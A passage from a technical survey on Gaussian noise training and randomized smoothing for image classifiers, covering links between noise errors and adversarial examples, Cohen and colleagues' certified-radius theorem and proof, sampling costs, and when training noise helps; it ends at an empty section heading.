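Two-dimensional slices through the input space showed boundaries that looked nearly flat. In one ImageNet slice, 0.1 percent of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 received a particular wrong class. The half-space model puts the nearest error of that class at 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found an error only 0.024 from the same image, so a good prediction for one class doesn't locate the nearest error overall. In a CIFAR-10 slice with σ = 0.04, the reported error rate of 0.21 percent implies a distance of 0.115, while the attack found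 an error at 0.159. (Ford and colleagues print 0.081 as the prediction, which would match an error rate of 2.1 percent.)

They also measured the distance from noisy copies of test images to the nearest error, for which the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives an upper bound. For each test image they took 1,000 noisy copies and attacked each with 200 steps of PGD. The median distances were close to the largest that the inequality allows. Changing the shape of the error set could therefore move errors only slightly further from these noisy images, and moving them much further requires a lower error rate in noise.

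### Low error in noise is hard to achieve

Noise training does not bring the error rate on new noisy images close to zero. Ford and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at the same σ.

| σ | Training accuracy in noise | Test accuracy in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

At σ = 0.15 the network classifies noisy copies of its training images almost perfectly but misclassifies more than a fifth of noisy test images. It overfits despite the noise because the gradient penalty acts only around the training images.

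The errors were also spread over many images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40 percent of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1 percent. Under the half-space model, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

### The exception on MNIST

The link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks did not hold for an adversarially trained MNIST network. This network withstood attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3, but it was less accurate than an ordinary network on images with random noise. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2 percent of test images correctly, against 96.9 percent for the ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black or white, the figures were 27.5 and 81.4 percent.

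MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can learn to threshold them. Suppose it rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. Changing a fully black or white pixel by up to 0.3 then has no effect. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 flips each pixel with probability 4.8 percent, or about 37 of the 784 pixels in an image, even though its typical Euclidean length is 8.4, the same as that of an attack that changes every pixel by 0.3.

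A threshold is far from linear, so the half-space model does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues' linear formula also fails for MNIST, where it predicted that 56.7 percent of images would survive an attack and 95.3 percent did. It was close for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where it predicted 55.0 percent and 56.2 percent survived.

This exception also limits a test that Ford and colleagues recommend, which is to check that a new defence improves accuracy in Gaussian noise before claiming that it is robust. They found no such improvement in several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had shown to rely on gradient masking. The test would have exposed these defences, but it would also have rejected the MNIST network, which does resist the attacks it was trained against.

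### Common corruptions

If noise training made networks more stable in general, it should also help with other kinds of image corruption. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, benchmarks that apply corruptions such as blur, fog and compression at five levels of severity. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five levels. The noise-trained network was trained with σ up to 0.1.

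| Corruption | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 91.8 | 82.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 90.0 | 85.4 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 71.6 | 80.5 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 58.9 | 77.0 |

Noise training and adversarial training have nearly the same overall average accuracy, but noise training is better on noise and adversarial training is better on every kind of blur. Both do much worse than ordinary training on fog and reduced contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy is 85.7 percent for the ordinary network, 55.3 percent for the adversarially trained one and 19.4 percent for the noise-trained one. Training with more noise (σ up to 0.4) did not help, and the overall average was 74.7 percent, below the ordinary network's.

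A likely reason is that noise training makes a network ignore small differences between pixels. Fog and low contrast shrink all the differences, including the ones that identify the object.

On ImageNet-C, noise training raised average accuracy from 45.0 to 52.6 percent. This average excludes Gaussian noise, which the network was trained on, but includes two similar corruptions, shot noise and impulse noise, which account for about two thirds of the improvement. On the other nine corruptions in the average, accuracy rose from 46.4 to 49.4 percent. Accuracy fell from 60.0 to 54.0 percent on fog and from 45.2 to 39.0 percent on contrast.

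Small changes in procedure also affected accuracy. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained ImageNet network had 57 percent accuracy when the noise was added in memory, but 10 percent on the benchmark's published files, which were compressed images. A person can barely see the difference between the two versions.

### One phenomenon or two problems

Ford and colleagues conclude that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon. The best evidence is that distances to errors followed the half-space line under three kinds of training. The better performance in noise after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and the failure of the gradient-masking defences on both measures also support this conclusion.

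Other results suggest that resisting noise and resisting attacks are separate problems, because a method can improve one much more than the other. Carlini and Wagner found that noise training moved errors by only 18 to 30 percent. In the 2025 PRBench comparison, noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks were more accurate than adversarially trained ones on clean images, but their accuracy fell to about zero under strong attacks. The MNIST network shows that protection against an attack does not always protect against noise.

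On CIFAR-10 the two readings are compatible, because the half-space line implies that noise training should protect weakly. For the nearest error to be at least 0.5 away, the error rate at σ = 0.25 must be at most 2.3 percent, but a network trained on that noise misclassifies 37.8 percent of noisy test images. An attack that changes each pixel by 8/255 can move an image a distance of 1.74. If it pointed straight at the boundary, resisting it would require an error rate of about 1 percent at σ = 0.75. Noise that strong hides most of the image, since pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

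The line therefore relates the two kinds of error, but it does not make noise training a practical way to achieve worst-case robustness. Adversarial training achieves more robustness, partly by reducing errors in noise and partly by moving errors farther away than the line predicts.

### Noise shaped by attacks

Concentrating the noise in the directions that attacks use can strengthen noise training. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) did this inside a small convolutional network that classifies Fashion-MNIST clothing images. They attacked the training images and recorded how the second layer's activations changed. They then added to that layer Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those changes, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest on clean images. According to the small-noise formula, such noise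 penalizes slopes mainly in the directions that attacks exploit.

The table gives the percentage of test images the network classified correctly under four attacks at strength ε = 0.16. "Separate variances" means independent noise in each unit, with the variance taken from the attacks. "Equal variance" means the same variance in every unit. All the noise had the same total variance.

| Attack | Full covariance | Separate variances | Equal variance | No noise |
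|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 50 | 39 | 35 | 16 |
| PGD | 35 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| AutoPGD | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Square | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |

AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square uses only the network's outputs. (The text of the paper gives 55 percent under AutoPGD at ε = 0.166, but this figure matches the results for ε = 0.10.)

The noise stays in the network at test time, which makes the attacks harder to judge. Each gradient depends on the noise drawn for that step, so a single gradient may point in a poor direction. If the true gradient has length 1 and the random error has length 3, a single gradient has a cosine of about 0.32 with the true direction, while the average of 100 gradients has a cosine of about 0.96. Kannan and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that other researchers had broken defences that use random noise at test time.

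Preble and colleagues describe no such averaging, so their figures may overstate robustness. PGD left fewer correct predictions than the single-step attack and Square did, which is some evidence against masked gradients, since they often produce the opposite order. But noise can also mislead Square, because it compares the network's outputs from one query to the next.

Even so, adversarial training did better, with 74 percent accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57 percent for structured noise. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training because it adjusts every layer. Plain Gaussian noise, added to the input in both training and testing, generally protected better than structured noise against weak and moderate attacks, but worse against strong ones.

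The source of the covariance matters less for attacks than for corruptions. When Preble and colleagues took the covariance from images with random Gaussian noise instead of attacked ones, accuracy under AutoPGD fell from 72 to 69 percent at ε = 0.04 but rose from 25 to 33 percent at ε = 0.18. The early layers evidently turn both kinds of disturbance into similar changes, which fits the view that the two are related. Noise based on one natural corruption, such as blur or rotation, usually did little against the others. Against motion blur, accuracy was 30 percent without noise, 29 percent with equal-variance noise, and 64 percent with noise based on motion blur.

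### Networks that predict quantities

When a network predicts a quantity instead of a class, the difference between the effects of random and chosen perturbations can be seen directly in its output. In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) trained networks to find the corners of a cube in a 41 by 41 pixel image. In a conventionally trained network, the gradient of one output had length 0.71. If the network is roughly linear, the worst perturbation of length 1 changes that output by about 0.71, more than twice its standard deviation over the data, while a random perturbation of the same length typically changes it by only about 0.017.

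Avrutskiy also points to a drawback of teaching a network to keep its output unchanged when the input changes, as noise training does. Some changes to the image should change the answer, because they make it look like a picture of a cube in a slightly different position. Noise training keeps the target fixed for these changes too, so it penalizes part of the slope that the task requires.

Avrutskiy's alternative trains the network to match the cube whose image is closest to the disturbed one. The derivatives of this target specify how much the output should change for any small disturbance. He reports that the resulting network was twice as robust and five times as accurate as the best network trained to keep its output unchanged. The method needs a formula or a smooth description of the set of possible images, which is available for a rendered cube but usually not for ordinary photographs.

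## Randomized smoothing: how noise at prediction time gives a guarantee

Unlike ordinary input-noise training, randomized smoothing also adds noise at prediction time. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer, so a small region of errors near the input has little effect on the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an attacker must move the input before the most common answer can change.

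### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

The base classifier f is any function that returns a class, usually a trained network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose on a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ξ) = c)

where ξ is Gaussian noise, as before. Let A be the most likely class at x, p_A its probability, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is that g returns A at every input closer to x than the certified radius

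R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the network can have any size, architecture or number of kinks. The proof uses no small-noise approximation. The formula still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which matters because a user can only estimate these probabilities.

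### Proof for two classes

We know that f returns A on at least a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of x. For a fixed perturbation δ, we want to find the smallest fraction of noisy copies of x + δ on which such an f could return A. If that fraction is above one half, δ cannot change the prediction.

Start with the two clouds of noisy copies. At a point z, the density of the cloud around x + δ divided by the density of the cloud around x is

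exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction.

Now look for the worst base classifier. It must return A on a region that holds a fraction p_A of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. The best way to build such a region is to include the points with the lowest density ratio first, which gives the half-space

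H = { z : δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A) }

No other region does better than H. Let W be any region that holds at least as much of the first cloud as H does. Then the part of W outside H holds at least as much of the first cloud as the part of H outside W. Every point outside H has a higher density ratio than every point inside it, so the part of W outside H also holds at least as much of the second cloud as the part of H outside W. W therefore holds at least as much of the second cloud as H. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

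It remains to measure H under the second cloud. Along the direction of δ, the second cloud is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, and its mean lies ‖δ‖ beyond x. The boundary of H lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. The worst possible probability of class A is therefore

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which completes the proof. At σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the probability of A is at least 0.91 after a perturbation of length 0.25 and at least 0.63 after one of length 0.5.

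With more than two classes, the worst case is that class A and the runner-up occupy half-spaces on opposite sides, so that A loses as much probability as possible and the runner-up gains as much as possible. Setting the two probabilities equal gives the general formula.

The dimension d does not appear in the proof, because only the noise along δ matters. But the √d gap between random and chosen perturbations remains. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, and it gives a guarantee against perturbations up to length 0.58.

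### Another proof, through slopes

Cohen and colleagues note that two other groups, led by Levine and by Salman, published a more general result soon afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability that f returns a given class on a noisy copy of x. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a slope of at most 1/σ everywhere. If this value is 2.33 at x, an attacker must move x by at least 2.33σ to bring it down to zero, where p is one half.

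This version relates more closely to gradient penalties. Training with input noise only encourages small slopes near the training examples, but averaging over noise at prediction time limits the slope at every input, whatever the base classifier has learned.

### Why the bound is tight

If we know only p_A and p_B, we cannot certify a radius larger than R. For any perturbation δ longer than R, the half-space construction gives a base classifier that has exactly these probabilities at x but whose smoothed version changes its answer at x + δ. With Gaussian noise, the perturbations we can certify from p_A and p_B alone therefore form exactly a ball of radius R.

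Earlier bounds were looser. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method as PixelDP in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2019). They used an inequality from differential privacy, which limits how much noisy output can reveal about one person's record, to limit how much a small change in the image can alter the vote. Li and colleagues used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Passing two distributions of noisy images through the same classifier cannot increase the divergence between them, so the top class cannot change while that divergence is small enough.

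At σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the differential-privacy bound gives a radius of 0.14, the Rényi bound 0.48 and the exact bound 0.58. All three apply to the same smoothed classifier, so the larger radii come only from better proofs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, also ranks the exact worst-case approach best of the three.

### Whose errors the guarantee rules out

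For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes nothing. The noise is equally likely to push the score w·x + b up or down, so more than half of the noisy copies fall on the same side of the boundary as x, and g agrees with f. The share on that side is Φ(|w·x + b|/(σ‖w‖)), and putting it into the formula gives

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

which is the true distance to the boundary. Take w = (3, 4) and a score of 2.5, so the boundary is 0.5 away. At σ = 0.25, 97.7 percent of the votes agree, and at σ = 1 only 69.1 percent do, but the certified radius is 0.5 both times.

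A nonlinear network differs from its smoothed version, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed version. Suppose the base classifier is correct everywhere except in a thin slab between 0.05 and 0.06 from x. At σ = 0.25, about 1.6 percent of the noisy copies land in the slab, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 0.54. The base classifier still makes errors at a distance of 0.05, and the certificate gives no protection against them if someone runs the base classifier alone to save time.

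R has the same form as the half-space estimate of the distance to a network's nearest error, which is only approximate. For the smoothed classifier, however, a half-space is the worst case, so the distance to its nearest error is at least R whatever shape the errors take.

The smoothed classifier can be far more robust than its certified radius suggests. The thin slab never holds more than 1.6 percent of the noise, wherever the input is, so the smoothed classifier is right everywhere and its true radius is infinite. If the slab is widened to cover everything within 0.66σ of x on both sides, the base classifier is wrong at x itself. The smoothed classifier is still right everywhere, because the slab never holds more than 49 percent of the noise, but the formula certifies a radius of only 0.025σ at x. Cohen and colleagues prove that such examples can make the certified radius arbitrarily small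 while the true radius stays infinite. The bound is nevertheless the best possible given only the vote shares.

The certificate also concerns only whether the prediction changes. A smoothed classifier can give a wrong answer with a large certified radius, so researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

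### Computing a certificate

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most common class as the candidate for A.
2. Classify a new and much larger set, 100,000 in their experiments, and count the votes for that candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count, such that the bound exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α. They use α = 0.001.
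4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The first two steps need separate samples. Using the same votes to choose the class and estimate its probability would make the estimate too high on average, because the procedure would favour whichever class happened to get more votes than expected.

Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive class A. The lower bound is about 0.989, and at σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.57, instead of the 0.58 that a known probability of 0.99 would give. If 99 of only 100 copies had received class A, the bound would be 0.911 and the radius 0.34. If 50,300 of 100,000 copies received class A, it would probably be the most likely class, but the lower bound would be 0.498, which is below one half, so the procedure would abstain.

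The procedure sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to one class. This gives a smaller certified radius than the full formula when those votes are spread over several classes. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.77σ, and the simplified one gives 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues observed that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up.

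Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, the lower confidence bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), so the radius can be at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

At the bottom of the table, taking ten times as many samples adds only about half a σ to the radius. A user who wants a much larger radius has to increase σ.

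Predicting without a certificate takes far fewer noisy copies of the input. The procedure compares the votes for the top two classes and returns the top class only if a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven with probability at most α. Otherwise it abstains. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes shared between two classes, the split must be at least 67 to 33. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, prediction with 100 copies was correct for 65 percent of test images and abstained on 12 percent, taking 0.15 seconds per image. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent.

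A deployed classifier may receive an input that has already been altered. A certificate computed around the altered input still shows that the original would have received the same class, if the attacker moved it by less than R. An attacker who stays within the original input's certified radius can't change the smoothed classifier's answer, but can move the input to a point where the top two classes are almost tied. The sampling procedure will often abstain there.

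### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Before 2019, certification methods that analysed a network's layers had not scaled to full-size ImageNet images. For each of three noise levels, Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on images with that noise and then smoothed it with the same noise. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 500 test images. The radius 0 column gives the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy, counting abstentions as errors.

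| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros follow from the sampling limit. At σ = 0.25 no image can have a certified radius above 0.95, so accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero however good the network is. The summary table in their paper gives σ = 0.50 for the 19 percent at radius 2.0, but the same limit rules that out. A perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel value by the full range of 255, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 each.

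Each certificate can be wrong with probability up to 0.001, so these figures are approximate. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for the whole test set, which replaces the 49 percent at radius 0.5 with a lower bound of 48 percent that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.

Later work improved these figures mainly through better base classifiers. Many recent systems pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise, and then classify the cleaned image. The theorem still applies, with f as the denoiser and classifier combined. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues also trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). Sun, Mao and Vechev let the noise level vary between images (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025). The table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet,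 next to the best 2019 figure at each radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | not reported |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they tested on only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. They also drew 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000. With 10,000 copies, a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1 requires that at most three copies receive a different class, so the uncertainty in the 29 percent at that radius comes from the small number of images, not from a lenient test.

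### Accuracy lost to noise

A larger σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also hides more of the image and lowers p_A. In the 2019 experiments, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced ordinary accuracy from 67 to 44 percent. Stronger networks also lose a lot of accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6 percent accuracy without smoothing for BEiT-large, a much larger image classifier. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the same type of classifier, applied to images cleaned by a diffusion denoiser, scored 74.4 percent when smoothed at σ = 0.5 and 56.0 percent at σ = 1.

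The best σ differs between images, so Sun and colleagues choose it separately for each one. The theorem does not allow this directly, because its proof compares two noise distributions with the same σ, and an attacker's perturbation could change a σ that depends on the input. They therefore use two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses σ for the image and certifies a radius within which that choice cannot change. The second classifies the image with the chosen σ and certifies its own radius. The prediction is certified within the smaller of the two radii, and the total failure probability is at most the sum of the two classifiers' failure probabilities.

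On ImageNet the benefit is modest. A single classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did slightly better than their method at every radius up to 1.5 (64.4 against 60.6 percent at radius 0.5, for example), and one with σ fixed at 1 did better at radius 2.0 (24.0 against 17.0 percent). But their method gives one system that does reasonably well at both small and large radii, whereas σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2.0 and σ = 1 loses 18 points of ordinary accuracy.

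### Sampling cost and the chance of a false certificate

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. For each small CIFAR-10 image, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds with 10,000 noisy copies and a diffusion denoiser, and 23 seconds with their two classifiers.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. Its method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the method relies on this approximation, so its certificates depend on how well it accounts for the approximation's error.

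*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a competing method with deterministic guarantees, objects that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network to certify an image. It also argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1 percent is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering this rate would take many more samples.

The first objection is fair, but the sampling formula gives little support to the claim about false certificates. With 100,000 copies, reducing the allowed failure probability α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy changed little as they varied α. But sampling can't reduce the failure probability to zero, so an application that needs an absolute guarantee has to use another method.

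### Weak guarantees against ℓ∞ perturbations

The certified radius is an ℓ2 distance, but many attacks work within an ℓ∞ limit instead. Changing all d coordinates by ε gives a perturbation of length ε√d, so a certified radius of R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to

ε = R/√d

On CIFAR-10, the common limit of 8/255 therefore requires a radius of 1.74. At the smaller radius of 1.5, the best certified accuracy Cohen and colleagues reached was 14 percent.

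For ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388. The 2019 result at radius 0.5 covers changes of about a third of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. A radius of 3.0 covers about two steps. Covering eight steps takes a radius of 12.2, which requires σ = 5.2 when p_A = 0.99, and noise that strong would hide almost all of the image.

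Cohen and colleagues show that doubling the width and height of an image can double the certified radius R. A classifier can average each 2×2 block of pixels, which halves the standard deviation of the noise, so it tolerates twice the σ. But √d also doubles, so higher resolution does not increase R/√d.

The tightness result implies that, with Gaussian noise, no proof that uses only the vote shares can give a larger ℓ∞ guarantee. When ε exceeds R/√d, the corners of the ℓ∞ region lie outside the ball of radius R, and for each corner some base classifier has the same vote shares at the original input but a different smoothed prediction at the corner. A larger guarantee would need more information about the network or a different kind of noise.

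Li and colleagues showed that replacing Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, gives a guarantee in the ℓ1 norm instead of the ℓ2 norm. If λ is the scale of the noise, the ℓ1 radius is −λ ln(1 − p_A + p_B), or 3.9λ for p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. This makes the ℓ∞ problem worse, since changing every coordinate by ε has an ℓ1 size of εd, and the certified radius must be divided by d instead of √d to get an ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other distributions might suit other norms, and their theorem does not rule this out because it covers only Gaussian noise.

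## Noise training for the network inside a smoothed classifier

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is large only if the base classifier gives the right label to most noisy copies of an image. A network trained only on clean images rarely does this, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with Gaussian input noise of the same σ as for prediction. Noise training here has to make the network recognise noisy images, not just vary smoothly around clean ones as in Bishop's analysis.

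### Noisy images barely overlap with clean ones

In many dimensions, Gaussian noise almost never falls near its mean. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The probability that it is less than half as long is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but this noise typically makes them differ by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average size of these differences is therefore enough to distinguish a noisy image from a clean one almost without error. A network trained only on clean images has had no training on inputs like those it receives inside a smoothed classifier.

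In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) smoothed CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without noise and measured accuracy for each of the ten classes. The table gives percentages.

| σ | Clean training: lowest class | Median class | Highest class | Noise training: lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 15 | 100 | 67 | 94 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 55 | 90 |
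| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 46 | 84 |

Without smoothing, the clean-trained network's median class accuracy was 91 percent. With smoothing at σ = 0.5, the network got almost every image of one class right and none from most of the others, so it evidently gave nearly all noisy images the same label. On ImageNet, median class accuracy fell from 78 percent without smoothing to 52, 10 and 0 percent at the same three noise levels.

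Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, likewise found that smoothing was not effective without noise training.

### Why the training loss bounds the smoothed loss

Cohen and colleagues justify noise training with Jensen's inequality. Let p(z) be the probability that the network's softmax output gives to the correct class at input z. The smoothed classifier depends on how often the network is right on noisy copies, and the average of p(x + ξ) over the noise is a smooth stand-in for that share. We would therefore like to minimize

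−ln( mean of p(x + ξ) )

Training on noisy inputs with cross-entropy instead minimizes

mean of −ln p(x + ξ)

The function −ln is convex, and Jensen's inequality states that the mean of a convex function is at least the function of the mean. The noise-training loss is therefore never smaller than the smoothed loss, and lowering it lowers a ceiling on the smoothed loss. (Mohapatra and colleagues call it a lower bound, which reverses the inequality.)

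The noise-training loss can be far above the smoothed loss it bounds. Suppose p is 0.99 on 90 percent of the noisy copies and 0.001 on the rest. The smoothed loss is 0.115, while the noise-training loss is 0.70, nearly all of it from the 10 percent with low p. Raising p on those copies from 0.001 to 0.01 would cut the training loss by 0.23 without changing any copy's vote.

The argument also approximates votes with softmax probabilities. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir derived a bound that avoids this approximation, in which the share of wrong votes is at most the mean noisy loss divided by ln 2. A mean loss of 0.05 then implies a certified radius of at least 1.46σ, but above 0.35 the bound guarantees no radius.

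### Far outside the small-noise regime

The gradient penalty does not describe training at these noise levels. In the earlier logistic model, with a weight vector of length 10 and an example with margin 5, noise with σ = 0.5 in each coordinate moves the score by about 5, which is enough to reach the decision boundary. The gradient-penalty formula gives an increase in loss of 0.083, but the actual increase is about 0.49. The score is linear in this model, so the whole discrepancy comes from the shape of the loss. In a deep network, the score is also nonlinear over such distances, which is a second source of error.

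Squared error still splits exactly into error and variance, but at this σ the variance depends on the network's behaviour far from x rather than on its slope at x. The kernel formula of Koistinen and Holmstrom is more useful here. For any σ, the best possible output at a noisy image z is the probability of each class given z.

Cohen and colleagues reached the following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with noise training alone, using a 110-layer network.

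| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

They also varied the training noise while keeping the prediction noise at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy was highest when the two matched, and too little training noise seemed to hurt more than too much.

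### When training noise helps and when it hurts

Pal and Sulam (2023) proved in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* that noise training does not always help. They studied two classes and compared the smoothed classifier's errors on clean inputs with and without training noise. Whether the noise helps depends on what they call the interference distance, which measures how far apart the separate regions of one class lie. They did not study certified accuracy, but it can never exceed accuracy on clean inputs.

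Their one-dimensional construction shows how noise training can help. As a numerical example, suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line, with class 1 on the strips from −5 to −1 and from 1 to 5 and class 0 elsewhere. The smoothing noise is uniform on an interval of width 17. A network that has learned the strips exactly gives class 1 at most 8/17 of the votes, or 47 percent, so the smoothed classifier always predicts class 0 and misclassifies both strips.

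If we train the network with uniform noise of width 6, a noisy input in the gap between the strips comes from class 1 two thirds of the time, so the network learns to answer class 1 from −5 to 5. Class 1 then wins the vote everywhere in that range. The smoothed classifier now errs only in the gap, so it is wrong over a length of 2 instead of 8. If we move the strips so that the gap is 8 wide, the training noise no longer fills it. The network learns the same strips as it did without noise, and smoothing erases them again.

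Noise training can also do harm. Suppose class 1 fills a ball of radius R in d dimensions and class 0 fills the space around it evenly. Because the ball's surface curves, more than half of the noise added to a point on its edge falls outside, so noise training shrinks the learned ball to a radius of about √(R² − σ²d). Smoothing at the same σ shrinks it further, to about √(R² − 2σ²d). With d = 3,072, σ = 0.25 and R = 20, smoothing alone leaves a radius of 14.4, while noise training followed by smoothing leaves 4. Pal and Sulam prove a similar result for uniform noise and ball-shaped regions that lie farther apart than the noise reaches. For such data, any amount of training noise increases the errors.

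They tested this on discs of radius 10 placed at random in a 100 by 100 square. When the discs were at least 3 units apart, training noise never helped. With smaller gaps, it helped once the smoothing was strong enough. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some training noise always helped, and the best amount often differed from the amount used for smoothing. Cohen and colleagues found that matching the two amounts is best, but they measured certified accuracy, so the results don't conflict.

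Pal and Sulam suggest that real images therefore have a small interference distance. Their experiments do not establish this, because their theory assumes a network that classifies every input correctly, including noisy ones. A network trained on clean photographs does not meet this assumption, and this alone can explain why training with noise helps.

Their derivation treats the ideal noise-trained output at z as the average of the clean output h(z − v) over the noise v, which is correct when the inputs are spread evenly around z. In general, Bayes' rule also weights each possible clean input by how common it is, as in the kernel formula. In the ball example, if the space around the ball contained no data, every noisy input would come from class 1, and noise training would enlarge the region instead of shrinking it. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so this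 case is probably closer to real data.

### Lost labelings and shrinking classes

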